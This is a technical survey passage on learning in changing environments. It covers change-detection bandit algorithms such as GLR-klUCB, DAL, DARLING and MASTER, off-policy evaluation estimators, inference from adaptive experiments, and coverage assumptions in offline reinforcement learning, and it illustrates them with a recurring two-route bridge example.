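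Detection-and-restart methods keep all their data until they have evidence of a change. They combine a learner for fixed environments with a change detector and *forced exploration*, a schedule of probes that the agent must carry out regardless of its current estimates. One example is Monitored UCB (M-UCB), which Cao and colleagues published in 2019. As Besson and colleagues describe it, M-UCB takes the latest $w$ results of an action and compares the average of the first half with the average of the second. If the difference exceeds a threshold, it discards the records of all actions and starts learning again. The operator needs to know the smallest change that matters to choose $w$ and the threshold, and the number of changes to set the amount of forced exploration.

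GLR-klUCB, the algorithm of Besson and colleagues, removes both requirements. It works as follows.

1. At regular intervals, the agent takes each action once. These are the forced probes.
2. On all other rounds, it follows klUCB.
3. After each round, it runs a change test on the record of the action it has just taken.
4. If the test raises an alarm, the agent clears its records and starts again with a higher rate of probing.

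The test is a *generalized likelihood ratio* (GLR) test. CUSUM needs to know the success rates before and after the change, while the GLR test estimates both from the data. It tries every way of cutting a record of $m$ results into an earlier and a later part and computes

$$\max_{s<m}\Bigl[\,s\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat\mu_{1:s},\hat\mu_{1:m}) + (m-s)\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat\mu_{s+1:m},\hat\mu_{1:m})\Bigr].$$

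Here $\hat\mu_{i:j}$ is the average of results $i$ to $j$, and $\mathrm{kl}(x,y)$ is the KL divergence between success rates $x$ and $y$. The formula measures how much better two separate rates fit the record than a single rate does. The detector raises an alarm when this value reaches a threshold. Besson and colleagues recommend a threshold of $\ln(m^{3/2}/\delta)$ in practice, where a smaller $\delta$ means fewer false alarms.

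Suppose B has had 50 successes in 100 trips before the bridge opens, and $\delta$ is $1/\sqrt{50{,}000}$. If 11 of the first 12 trips after the opening succeed, the evidence is 4.4 and the threshold is 12.5. If 45 of the first 50 succeed, the evidence is 13.0 and the threshold is 12.9, so the alarm goes off. The test needs about four times as many visits as CUSUM did above, partly because it has to estimate the success rates and partly because it allows fewer false alarms. Using 50 visits in the loss formula doubles the smallest total loss to 632 and the best share of probes to 3.2%.

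GLR-klUCB estimates how often the environment changes from its own alarms, and sets the rate of probing accordingly. After $k-1$ restarts, the share of forced rounds is $\alpha_0\sqrt{kA\ln T/T}$, where $A$ is the number of actions and $\alpha_0$ is a constant that the operator picks. With two routes, 50,000 trips and $\alpha_0 = 1$, the agent starts with 2.1% forced trips, half of them on route B, and the forced share doubles after three restarts.

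The regret guarantee for GLR-klUCB has the square-root form, but it depends on a *separation assumption*, which requires enough time between change points for the agent to detect one change and collect fresh data before the next. The gap must be of order $\sqrt{TA\ln T}/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the size of the smallest change. For a change of 0.4 in a run of 50,000 trips, that is about 6,500 trips, ignoring constants. The regret bound also grows as $1/\Delta^2$. Besson and colleagues suspect that this factor comes from their proof method, which requires the algorithm to detect every change, even those that matter little.

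AdSwitch (Auer et al., 2019) does not need the separation assumption. It sometimes picks a change size at random, then takes a discarded action enough times in a row to detect a change of that size. It achieves near-optimal regret without knowing the number of changes. But its computing time grows with the fourth power of the length of the run, and GLR-klUCB had much lower regret in Besson and colleagues' simulations.

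### Covering sets

Trying every action in turn takes too long when there are many, as when a program chooses among dozens of language models for each query. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) limits the probes to a *covering set*, a small set of actions chosen so that any change worth detecting alters the results of at least one. Its method, DAL, works with any suitable learner and detector. DAL plays each action in the covering set once, lets the learner choose actions for a long stretch, and repeats this cycle until the detector raises an alarm.

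The size of the covering set depends on what the user knows about the problem. If each reward is a weighted sum of ten known features of the action, ten suitably different actions cover all the others, no matter how many there are. If the agent picks three items out of twelve and sees the result for each, four picks are enough. If it picks three items out of eight and sees only their total, three picks would include every item, but it needs eight because a gain on one item could cancel out a loss on another. A covering set replaces some probes with assumptions about how actions are related. If a single action's reward can change in a way that the assumed formula rules out, the agent may again miss the change.

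DAL's regret bound adds the regret from probing to the regret the learner would have if it restarted at each true change point. The probing term again grows like the square root of the product of the number of changes and the length of the run. The guarantee requires that at least one monitored average shifts noticeably at each change and that change points are far enough apart.

Gerogiannis and colleagues tested DAL in simulations of nine kinds of bandit, with runs of 50,000 rounds and about 9, 76 or 660 changes. It had lower regret than the rival methods, including some that received information about the changes. But these results are weak evidence about blind spots. With a covering set of ten actions, the schedule's formula gives one cycle of probes about every 166,000 rounds, which is longer than the whole run. The agent therefore makes one cycle of forced probes at the start and usually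 one after each restart. The version in these experiments also tests the data that the learner collects for its own purposes, so most of the evidence of changes must come from that data. In the linear benchmark, each change also redraws the rule that determines all the rewards, so the reward of the learner's preferred action nearly always changes too, whereas the bridge on route B can change without affecting the agent's preferred route.

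The same schedule also means that no change within 50,000 rounds can meet the separation assumption. Gerogiannis and colleagues say they don't enforce the assumption in their experiments, so DAL's good results there don't follow from its theorem.

### Probing when the agent has to travel

In a bandit, the agent can probe any action at any time, but in an MDP it must first reach the state where it wants to try the action. *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) studies tasks made up of $H$-step episodes. Its method, also called DARLING, sets aside entire episodes for probing, in which the agent chooses every action at random. Only the detector uses the data from these episodes, so the learner's regret guarantee for fixed environments still holds between restarts.

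DARLING keeps a separate record of rewards for each combination of state, action and step. It also keeps a record for each combination and possible next state, entering a 1 if the agent landed there and a 0 if it didn't, to track how often that transition occurs. It applies a test such as the GLR test to every record that has a new entry. With 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, there are 200 combinations and 2,200 records. An alarm on any record restarts the learner and clears all the records.

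Probing with random actions only works if those actions lead the agent to every place where something may change. *Reachability* is the assumption that the probing policy visits every relevant state with probability at least $p_m$. Each combination of state and action then gets a new observation in at least a fraction $p_m/A$ of the probing episodes, where $A$ is the number of actions.

The minimum probability can be tiny. Suppose a room lies behind ten junctions, each with two exits, and a wrong turn at any of them keeps the agent out of the room for the rest of the episode. An agent that chooses exits at random reaches the room about once in 1,024 episodes. Once there, it tries the right action half the time, so 12.5 observations take about 25,600 probing episodes. If 1.6% of episodes are used for probing, the total is about 1.6 million episodes. With twenty junctions, it would be over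 a billion. An agent that knows the way could go straight to the room, but if the change has also moved a door, the old directions may no longer work.

When there are infinitely many states, no policy can visit them all with a fixed minimum probability. In that case, DARLING requires the rewards and transitions to be linear in $d$ known features, and it probes $d$ combinations per step that together determine all the others. Gerogiannis and colleagues observe that if no such set exists, some changes can't be detected by any algorithm, for the same reason that trips by A can't reveal the bridge.

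The DARLING paper also proves what it describes as the first lower bound for piecewise stationary MDPs of this kind. For every algorithm, there is an environment with $S$ states and $N$ changes in which its regret over $T$ episodes is at least of order

$$\sqrt{S A H^3 N T}.$$

In the proof, the agent walks down a tree and picks an action at one of its leaves, which leads to a good or a bad final state. One known choice leads to the good state slightly more than half the time. In some stretches between change points, another choice is better still, and the proof places it where the algorithm is expected to look least often. If the episode length $H$ doubles, the resulting lower bound on the agent's loss nearly triples. Under the reachability and separation assumptions, DARLING achieves this bound up to logarithmic factors.

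DARLING had the highest total reward in all ten benchmarks with abrupt changes, five with small sets of states and actions and five with linear structure. Each run lasted 50,000 episodes, and the fastest setting averaged 659 changes, or one every 76 episodes. DARLING's assumptions failed in almost all of these tests, as Gerogiannis and colleagues acknowledge. For a problem where $SAH$ is 1,000, its formula starts with one probing episode in about 1,650. At that rate, DARLING would not probe at all between most changes in the fastest setting, so its high rewards probably come more from the learner it uses than from its detector.

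### A detector that never fires

Before DARLING, MASTER (Wei and Luo, 2021) was the leading method for learning in changing MDPs without advance knowledge of the changes. It runs copies of a learner over periods of different lengths and restarts if their total rewards are inconsistent with the regret guarantee for a fixed environment. It doesn't check rewards and transitions separately.

MASTER's detector fires when rewards violate a regret guarantee, but these guarantees contain large constants, so the rewards must be far from what was expected. Gerogiannis and colleagues calculate that in their simplest tabular test, MASTER would need at least $1.4 \times 10^{19}$ episodes before its detector could fire. For bandits, Huang and colleagues put the figure at 143 billion rounds. MASTER therefore never restarts in a run of realistic length.

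The DARLING paper also reports an error in MASTER's proof. MASTER uses coin flips to decide when to start each copy of the learner, and the proof calculates the probability of a flip's outcome given that the current block of rounds hasn't ended. But the block ends when a test raises an alarm, which depends on which copies are running and therefore on the flips. Given that the block hasn't ended, the flips no longer have their original probabilities and are no longer independent. Gerogiannis and colleagues see no easy way to fix the proof. The regret bound might still be true, but it needs a different proof.

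DARLING, DAL and the bandit paper by Huang and colleagues come from the same University of Illinois group, which has developed methods that compete with MASTER. The criticism of the proof doesn't depend on that, since anyone can check the step.

### Choosing where to probe

An agent with several alternatives can try them in turn or concentrate on those that look most likely to have changed. *Quickest Change Detection with Controlled Sensing* proposes the windowed Chernoff-CuSum procedure, which uses recent data to estimate which set of actions has changed, then takes the action in that set that would provide the most evidence. It also tries other actions at random on a shrinking share of the steps, in case the estimate is wrong. The procedure achieves the shortest possible delay when false alarms must be very rare, but it has to compare every possible set of changed actions, and there are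 1,023 such sets for ten actions.

*Learning Where to Look* (Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2026) replaces this search with a bandit algorithm, UCB. The paper's procedure, UCB-CuSum, uses each observation's log-likelihood ratio as the reward. This is the same quantity that CUSUM adds to its score, and UCB directs the agent towards the action where it is highest on average. The procedure clears UCB's records at regular intervals because otherwise UCB would settle on one action before the change and rarely check the others afterwards. UCB-CuSum has the same optimality guarantee as the earlier procedure and takes less computation.

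The simulations have ten data streams, and the agent can observe one at a time. After the change, two streams shift by 0.1 and one by 1. The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, so each observation of the large shift provides a hundred times as much evidence as an observation of a small one. A greedy procedure, which stays with a stream until its score falls to zero or sets off the alarm, can get stuck on a stream with a small shift. Observing the streams in turn did better than the greedy procedure, even though only one observation in ten comes from the most informative stream. UCB-CuSum had the shortest delays at any given false alarm rate.

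UCB-CuSum assumes that the agent knows the distributions before and after the change. Huang and colleagues also tried a version for unknown distributions, which uses the GLR test. In their simulation, it clearly outperformed taking turns, but they have no proof for it.

DAL includes a similar rule. In each block of probes, the agent first makes every probe once, then spends the remaining third of the block on the probes with the strongest evidence of change. Gerogiannis and colleagues compared this rule with making the probes in turn in linear bandits, this time with a detector that used only the probes.

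| Rounds | Average number of changes | Detected by taking turns | Detected with learned choice | Regret when taking turns | Regret with learned choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 9.3 | 5.1 | 6.3 | 3,055 | 3,083 |
| 1,000,000 | 15.7 | 13.1 | 13.9 | 20,989 | 18,320 |

In the shorter runs, taking turns missed nearly half of the changes. The learned choice missed about a third and detected the rest sooner, after 1,030 rounds on average instead of 1,624, but this didn't reduce regret. In the longer runs, the learned choice more than halved the detection delay and lowered regret by 13%. The regret figures fit the square-root law fairly well. From the shorter runs to the longer ones, $\sqrt{NT}$ grew by a factor of 5.8, and the regret from taking turns grew by a factor of 6.9.

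Learned choice can't replace the fixed round at the start of each block. Evidence about an action comes only from taking it, so without that round the rule could permanently exclude an action. In the two-route example, learned choice makes no difference because B is the only alternative to probe.

### When an agent can do without forced exploration

Besson and colleagues describe two settings in which algorithms need no forced exploration. In the first, which Mukherjee and Maillard studied in 2019, all actions change noticeably at the same time, as when heavy snow slows both routes. Every change then affects the data the agent already collects, so it can watch whichever route it is using and relearn both after an alarm.

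In the second setting, which Seznec and colleagues studied in 2020, rewards can fall but never rise. If B was worse than A when the agent last tried it, B can become the better route only if A falls below it, and the agent will see A fall because it is using A. B may have fallen too, but the agent will find out when it switches, and not knowing before then doesn't reduce its reward.

In both settings, regret can grow as slowly as $\ln T$ on some problems. Garivier and Moulines's result rules this out for an algorithm that must also handle changes of any kind. Its proof depends on an unused action that improves while everything else stays the same, and an algorithm needs forced exploration to guard against that one kind of change.

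Whether probing is worthwhile depends on how likely such an improvement is. Suppose that, with probability $p$, a bridge opens at the start of a run of 50,000 trips and stays open. An agent that never probes loses $10{,}000\,p$ successes on average, while an agent that uses the best share of probes for that probability loses about $316\sqrt{p}$. The two losses are equal at $p = 0.001$, so probing is worthwhile if the chance of a bridge is greater than about one in a thousand.

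## Can logged data show how a different policy would do?

An agent that takes route B on 1% of its trips also collects data about the policy of always taking B. *Off-policy evaluation* means estimating how one policy would perform from data collected under another. It addresses the hardest of a monitor's three questions, whether another policy would now do better, without running that policy. This matters most where a trial run is dangerous or forbidden. Li, Munos and Szepesvári (2014), in *On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation*, mention flying a helicopter with a new policy and testing a new treatment on patients.

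### Reweighting the log

The standard method needs one extra number in each record, the *propensity*, which is the probability with which the data-collecting policy chose the recorded action. Write $h(a \mid x)$ for the propensity of action $a$ in situation $x$, and $\pi(a \mid x)$ for the probability that the policy under evaluation, the *target policy*, would choose it. If $r(x,a)$ is the average reward, the target policy earns $\sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\,r(x,a)$ in situation $x$. Multiplying and dividing each term by $h$ gives

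$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\,r(x,a) = \sum_a h(a \mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{h(a \mid x)}\,r(x,a).$$

The right-hand side is an average over the actions that the data-collecting policy takes. An analyst can therefore multiply each recorded reward by the ratio $\pi/h$, its *importance weight*, and average the results over the log. If the target policy takes an action twice as often as the data-collecting policy, each record of that action counts double.

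The division works only if $h$ is positive wherever $\pi$ is, which is called the *support condition*. If the agent never takes B, the term for B drops out of the right-hand side. The estimate for "always B" is then zero however good B is, and the calculation gives no sign of the problem.

Suppose an agent logged 10,000 trips, taking B at random 1% of the time and A otherwise, and the target policy is to always take B. Each trip by B has a weight of $1/0.01 = 100$, and each trip by A has a weight of 0. If B's success rate is 0.5, about 50 of the roughly 100 trips by B succeed, so the estimate is about $100 \times 50/10{,}000 = 0.5$. The *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted records that would be as informative, is $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, where $w$ is the weight of each trip. Here it is about 100, or 1% of the log.

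Li and colleagues derive the exact variance of this estimate, which is $(V_1+V_2)/n$ for $n$ records. $V_1$ comes from randomness in the rewards and is $100 \times 0.25 = 25$ in the example. $V_2$ comes from randomness in which actions the agent took and is 24.75, so about half of the variance is unrelated to how well B performs. For example, if the agent happens to take B 120 times and succeeds 60 times, the estimate is 0.6, even though only half of those trips succeeded. With both sources of randomness included, the standard error, the typical size of the random error, is $\sqrt{49.75/10{,}000}$, or about 0.07.

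### Actions with zero propensity

Without any trips by B in the log, no estimator of B's success rate can guarantee a lower mean squared error than always answering 0.5. Suppose B always fails in one environment and always succeeds in another. By the identical-logs argument, any estimate $v$ computed from trips by A has the same distribution in both. Its squared error is $v^2$ in the first environment and $(1-v)^2$ in the second. These average at least 1/4, so the mean squared error is at least 1/4 in one or both environments. Always answering 0.5 gives exactly 1/4 in each.

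Li and colleagues prove a general version. If rewards average between 0 and 1, every estimator has an environment in which its mean squared error is at least

$$\tfrac14\,\pi(Z)^2\,p_Z,$$

where $Z$ is any set of actions, $\pi(Z)$ is the probability that the target policy takes one of them, and $p_Z$ is the probability that none appears in the log. With zero propensity, $p_Z$ stays at 1 however long the log is. With a propensity of 1 in 10,000, a log of 10,000 trips contains no trip by B 37% of the time, and the bound corresponds to a typical error of 0.3.

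A model can fill the gap by assuming a link between actions, as the snow rule did, but trips by A can't test that link. Without a model, we can only give the range of values that B could have.

### What better estimators improve

*Self-normalised* weighting divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. In the two-route example, the estimate becomes B's success rate over the trips that took it, and the standard error falls from 0.07 to 0.05. The gain is much larger if B succeeds every time. The self-normalised estimate is then exactly 1, while the plain estimate still has a standard error of 0.1 because the number of trips by B varies. Self-normalisation generally introduces a small bias that shrinks as the log grows.

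*Doubly robust* estimators start from a model $\hat r$ that predicts rewards, and use the weights only to correct its errors:

$$\hat v = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[\sum_a \pi(a \mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,a) + w_i\bigl(r_i - \hat r(x_i,a_i)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Suppose the model predicts 0.3 for B when the true rate is 0.5. The weighted errors average 0.2, so the estimate is 0.5 on average, with a standard error of 0.054. With a perfect model the standard error is 0.05. The estimator is called doubly robust because it is right on average if either the propensities or the model is right. No estimator can do much better here, since Li and colleagues show that in long logs the worst-case mean squared error can't fall below $V_1/n$, whose square root is again 0.05 here.

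Tasks with many steps are much harder. If each episode has 20 steps and the agent picks between two actions at random at each one, a target policy with a fixed choice at every step matches an average of one logged episode in $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576. A matching episode gets a weight of $2^{20}$ and all others get zero. A log of 10,000 episodes contains a match about 1% of the time, so the estimate is zero in about 99 logs out of 100 and far too high in the other. Its standard error is ten times the quantity it estimates. Weighting each reward only by the choices made up to that step helps with early rewards but not with late ones. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) reviews this "curse of horizon" and shows that doubly robust estimators built on the same products of weights have the same problem.

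*Marginalised* estimators avoid the product by weighting each record by two ratios. The first is the ratio of occupancies, which is how often the target policy would be in that state at that step divided by how often the logging policy is. The second is the ratio of the two policies' action probabilities at that step alone. Suppose the 20 steps run along a two-lane road, each action sets the lane for the next step, and the target policy always chooses left. At any step after the first, half of the logged episodes are in the left lane, and half of those choose left again. About 2,500 of the 10,000 records are then usable at each step, regardless of how the vehicle reached the lane.

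For an episode of $H$ steps, the mean squared error of the best such estimator is of order $H^2\tau_s\tau_a/n$, where $\tau_s$ and $\tau_a$ are the largest ratios of state occupancies and action probabilities. Yin and colleagues report that this error matches the theoretical lower limit when states and actions are few enough to count. In that setting, the estimator is equivalent to building a model of the environment from the logged transitions and calculating how the target policy would do in it. The method assumes that the recorded state includes everything that affects what happens next. If tyre wear does and the log omits it, the estimator mixes records from different situations. The method also has no advantage if each sequence of choices leads to a different place, because the occupancy ratio is then as large as the product it replaced.

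The last column of the table gives each estimator's answer for "always B" when the log contains no trip by B.

| Estimator | What it reduces | What it assumes | Answer if B is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weighting | Bias from the agent's choices | Known propensities | 0 |
| Self-normalised | Noise from how often B appears | Known propensities | 0/0, undefined |
| Doubly robust | Noise that a reward model can predict | Correct propensities or a correct model | The model's guess |
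| Marginalised | Growth of the weights over many steps | Complete states, finite occupancy ratios | 0, by convention |

### When support is thin

The data-collecting policy may visit some states, but much less often than the target policy would. Guarantees for doubly robust estimators in MDPs have usually assumed a fixed bound on the ratio of the target policy's occupancy to the data-collecting policy's, a condition related to concentrability in offline reinforcement learning. Mehrabi and Wager (2024) point out in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes under Weak Distributional Overlap* that this assumption fails even for a simple queue if the target policy lets customers arrive faster than the data-collecting policy does.

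In the textbook queue, the probability of finding $s$ customers is $(1-\rho)\rho^s$, where $\rho$ is the share of time the server is busy. If $\rho$ is 0.5 in the log and would be 0.6 under the target policy, the ratio of the target probability to the logged one is $0.8 \times 1.2^s$. This ratio is about 31 at 20 customers and about 1,200 at 40, and it has no upper limit, so a single long queue in the log can dominate the estimate.

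Mehrabi and Wager cap the ratios at a level that depends on the length of the log, which adds some bias but removes the extreme weights. If the squared ratio has a finite average, the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the log's length, as it would with bounded ratios. For the queue, this holds if the target policy keeps the server busy less than 71% of the time. Above 71%, the estimate still converges but more slowly, and they prove that no estimator can converge faster across a broad class of such problems. Their result covers states that are rare in the log, but the ratio must be finite in each of them.

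### When the environment changes during the log

Suppose the bridge opens halfway through the log of 10,000 trips and raises B's success rate from 0.5 to 0.9. About 50 trips by B come from each half, so the pooled estimate for "always B" is 0.7, the same as A's success rate. An analyst comparing the two policies would find no difference, although B is now the better route. The estimate is a correct average over the period of the log, but the operator needs to know how B does now.

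Splitting the log in half reveals the change: the two halves give estimates of 0.5 and 0.9, and the difference is nearly five times its standard error. If the agent had taken B on only 0.1% of trips, each half would contain about five trips by B, and the same difference would be only 1.5 times its standard error.

Support also has to hold within each period. Over the whole log, the klUCB learner from the previous section appears to cover B reasonably well, but nearly all of its trips by B come early, so the data from them may be out of date.

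Methods for changing environments assume different kinds of regularity. *Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments* (Liu, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) assumes that rewards change only at times the analyst knows. Pooling the most recent periods, a common approach, can introduce so much bias that confidence intervals miss the true value. The paper instead uses old data only to build the reward model in a doubly robust estimator, and computes the correction from new data alone. In the example, the old trips predict 0.5 for B, and the errors on the new trips raise the estimate to 0.9.

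A poor prediction makes the estimate noisier. With the old figure of 0.5, the standard error is 0.07. Liu and colleagues therefore add a regression that adjusts the old predictions to the new rewards. In this simple case, the regression reduces the standard error to 0.04. The known change points can simply be the start of each week, but if the bridge opens unannounced in midweek, the analyst first has to detect the change.

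Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, estimate how a policy will do at a future date. They assume that some pattern repeats, such as weekdays or seasons. Their estimator, OPFV, gives extra weight to past records from the same part of the cycle as the target date, and uses a reward model for whatever the cycle doesn't explain. Dividing the cycle more finely lowers the bias but leaves fewer records in each part. With eight seasons, only about 12 of the 100 trips by B fall in any one season, and the standard error for B rises to 0.14.

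In simulations, OPFV tracked future values well when the seasons explained much of the reward, and did no better than ordinary methods when they explained little. The researchers also used a version of OPFV to learn a policy for recommending videos from a month of data. The policy scored 1.67 on the following month's data, compared with 1.48 for the best competing method. This evidence is weak, because the scores had a standard deviation of 0.63 across ten runs and were themselves off-policy estimates.

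Prognosticator, an earlier method used for comparison, estimates a policy's value in each past period and extrapolates the trend. For B, a straight line through 0.5 and 0.9 gives an impossible success rate of 1.3 in the next period. Methods that extrapolate a cycle or a trend cannot predict that a bridge will open once and stay open.

Sometimes the agent causes the change itself. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that gets a daily reward of 8 for walking and 10 for running, but running wears out its motors and lowers all later rewards. If each day of running lowers later rewards by 1%, the robot gets less than 8 a day after 23 days of running. A method that attributes the decline to outside causes would still choose running, because on any given day the reward for running is higher than for walking.

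Chandak and colleagues' method, OPEN, first estimates the reward the target policy would have received in each past episode. It then estimates how that reward would have changed over time if the robot had followed the target policy all along. This requires a fixed rule for how performance changes, so that today's performance and today's policy determine the distribution of tomorrow's performance. Chandak and colleagues note that if changes are arbitrary, no useful prediction of future performance may be possible. OPEN also requires that, in every past episode, the robot had some chance of taking any action the target policy might take, so a robot that always runs can't use it to evaluate walking.

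### Data from an agent that learns

The examples so far have used fixed propensities. A learning agent changes its propensities in response to its results, which causes problems even if the environment never changes.

Suppose B succeeds half the time, and an agent tries it once, then a second time only if the first trip succeeds. Half of such agents record one failure, a quarter record two successes, and a quarter record one of each. The average recorded success rate is $0.5 \times 0 + 0.25 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.375$, below the true rate of 0.5. The average is too low because agents that fail on the first trip stop collecting the data that would correct their low estimate, while agents that succeed make another trip, which can correct their high one.

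Importance weighting removes this bias, but ordinary confidence intervals can still fail. They extend about two standard errors either side of the estimate, which assumes the estimate is roughly normally distributed. In *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019) simulate an experiment with two equally good arms. The agent splits the first half of the rounds evenly, then gives 90% of the second half to the arm that looks better. In the second half, an arm's records have a weight of 1.1 if it looked better and 10 if it looked worse, so they add nine times as much variance to its estimate if it looked worse. The estimate is right on average, but its distribution is a mixture of a narrow one and a wide one, which isn't normal however long the experiment lasts.

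Bibaut and Kallus (2024), in *Demistifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments*, trace the failure to the usual theorem's requirement that the total variance be predictable in advance. Each arm's ordinary average still has a normal distribution in the long run if the agent settles on an arm after a trial period that is short compared with the whole run, but not if the trial period takes up half the run.

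Hadad and colleagues restore normality by giving each record a second weight that evens out the variance. For example, using the square root of the propensity as this weight makes every round contribute about equally to the variance. The method works only if data on the arm keep accumulating. If an agent tries B a few times and then never again, no reweighting can make the estimate converge.

Even this repair doesn't work for deterministic learners. UCB algorithms don't randomise, so given the past, each propensity is either 0 or 1. Their logs may contain hundreds of trips by B, but the analyst can't weight them. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, calculate the bias of the ordinary average for UCB1, a standard UCB algorithm. For B on the two routes, their formula gives an average error of about $-0.11$ standard errors after 50,000 trips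 and $-0.08$ after 50 million. The bias is small, but it shrinks very slowly relative to the standard error. It is most serious when two routes are equally good, because both then have long records, which make the intervals narrow enough for the bias to matter. Wang and colleagues suggest using the formula to correct the estimate. They also find that algorithms that explore more have less bias and more regret.

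Another approach is to change the learner. *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization* (2026) studies how to keep regret close to the minimum while still producing data for which classical confidence intervals are valid. *Stable Thompson Sampling* (2025) has a similar goal and adds variance to the estimates in Thompson sampling, which picks each action with the probability that it is best. These methods help an operator who can choose the learner before it collects the data.

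Methods for valid inference limit how rarely a randomised learner can take an action. Theorists often assume that the propensity at trip $t$ is at least $t^{-\alpha}$. At this minimum, an agent would take B about 446 times in 50,000 trips if $\alpha = 0.5$, and about 20 times if $\alpha = 0.9$. Earlier methods required $\alpha$ to be about 0.5 or less, or made stronger assumptions. *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (Whitehouse, Brunskill and Syrgkanis, 2026) allows any $\alpha$ below 1. This excludes learners whose regret grows like $\ln T$, because they take inferior actions at a rate of order $1/t$, which corresponds to $\alpha = 1$.

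Whitehouse and colleagues estimate the gap between the best policy in a given class and a baseline, which is what an operator would want to know. Choosing a policy and evaluating it on the same data would favour policies that were lucky, so their method fits the best policy to the data so far, tests it on the next batch, and repeats this through the log. They applied it to an adaptive experiment on job assistance in Jordan. Their estimates were more cautious than those in the original analysis, but the researchers confirmed that matching the type of help to the person improved employment among Syrian refugees. The method treats the environment as fixed, so it would also average over the time before and after the bridge.

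The target policy may be a learner that changes as it collects data. *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (2026) fits a simulator to the log and runs the learner in it to get confidence intervals for the learner's average reward. This method also requires the data-collecting policy to explore enough.

### Intervals that hold at any time

A monitor reads the log as it grows, but an ordinary 95% interval is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. If an analyst checks the interval after every trip and stops when the result looks convincing, the chance of an error rises well above 5%. A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, all contain the true value at every time, where $\alpha$ is again the permitted error rate. The guarantee therefore holds however often the analyst checks and whenever they stop.

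*Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) constructs confidence sequences for off-policy evaluation. In one version, an imaginary gambler for each candidate value $v$ starts with one unit of money and bets before each trip on whether the next weighted reward will be above or below $v$. If $v$ is the true value, these bets are fair on average, however the agent has adapted its choices, so the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. The interval at any moment contains every $v$ for which the gambler's money has not yet reached $1/\alpha$.

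This solves both problems that a learning agent creates, since it doesn't require a normal distribution or propensities that settle down. The propensities must still be known, and positive for every action the target policy might take. They may get arbitrarily close to zero, but Waudby-Smith and colleagues explicitly exclude UCB-style logs because their propensities can equal zero.

The intervals are also wider than ordinary ones. For "always B" in the log of 10,000 trips with a fixed rate of 0.5, one of their simpler formulas gives a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.8, compared with 0.36 to 0.64 for an ordinary interval. From the ordinary interval, we can conclude that always taking B would be worse than A's 0.7. With this confidence sequence, it could still be better. Their other versions give narrower intervals but take more computation.

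The betting version assumes that the target policy's value is constant. In a simulation by Waudby-Smith and colleagues where the value shifts abruptly after 1,000 rounds, this version soon excludes the true average. They therefore provide a second kind of sequence that stays valid under arbitrary changes from outside. It covers the target policy's average value *so far*. If the bridge opens halfway through the log, that average is 0.7 at the end, so the interval correctly surrounds 0.7 even though B's current rate is 0.9.

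An analyst can estimate the target policy's more recent value by starting a second sequence of intervals later in the log. If the intervals from the two sequences don't overlap, the policy's value has very probably changed. But the second sequence starts with no data, so its intervals are wide at first.

Choosing among several policies adds the risk of discarding one that later becomes the best. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (Molitor, 2026) describes a procedure that starts with a list of candidates and removes any policy whose upper limit falls below another's lower limit. With high probability, it never removes the best policy, even if the analyst has no control over the data collection. The time needed to find the best policy grows roughly as $1/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is its lead over the runner-up. The guarantee assumes that each policy's value stays constant. In the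 two-route example, an analyst who starts before the bridge opens will eventually remove "always B", correctly, and stop, so the procedure will miss the change if the bridge opens the next day.

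## What do the coverage assumptions of offline reinforcement learning promise?

Off-policy evaluation scores a given policy, while *offline reinforcement learning* also chooses the policy, using a fixed log without collecting new data during learning. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education as applications. People are part of the environment in all of these, so accurate simulators are hard to build and experiments can do harm. The algorithm can learn only from what the log contains, so its guarantees depend on assumptions about *coverage*, the degree to which the data include the states and actions that another policy would visit.

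### The concentrability coefficient

The usual measure of coverage is the *concentrability coefficient* of a policy $\pi$, the largest ratio of the policy's occupancy to the data's:

$$C_\pi = \max_{s,a}\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^D(s,a)}.$$

Here $d^D(s,a)$ is the probability that a record in the log has state $s$ and action $a$. For the log of 10,000 trips in which the agent took B 1% of the time, the coefficient is 100 for "always B" and about 1.01 for "always A". If the agent had never taken B, the coefficient for "always B" would be infinite.

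Jiang and Xie show how the coefficient enters an error bound. Under conditions explained below, an estimate of a policy's return from $n$ records is wrong by at most a constant times

$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C_\pi\,\ln(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. $V_{\max}$ is the highest possible return and $|\mathcal F|$ is the number of value functions that the algorithm considers. Only the ratio $n/C_\pi$ matters. For "always B" it is 100, the same as the effective sample size under importance weighting. Over many steps the coefficient does much better than importance weighting, because it involves no products of weights. If the environment has one state and the logging policy picks one of two actions at random, the coefficient is at most 2, however many steps there are.

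### From every policy to one policy, and to features

The strongest assumption in the review by Yin and colleagues is that every state-action pair that any policy can reach has at least some minimum probability in the log. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, that minimum is usually at most $1/(SA)$, so a large environment requires a very large log.

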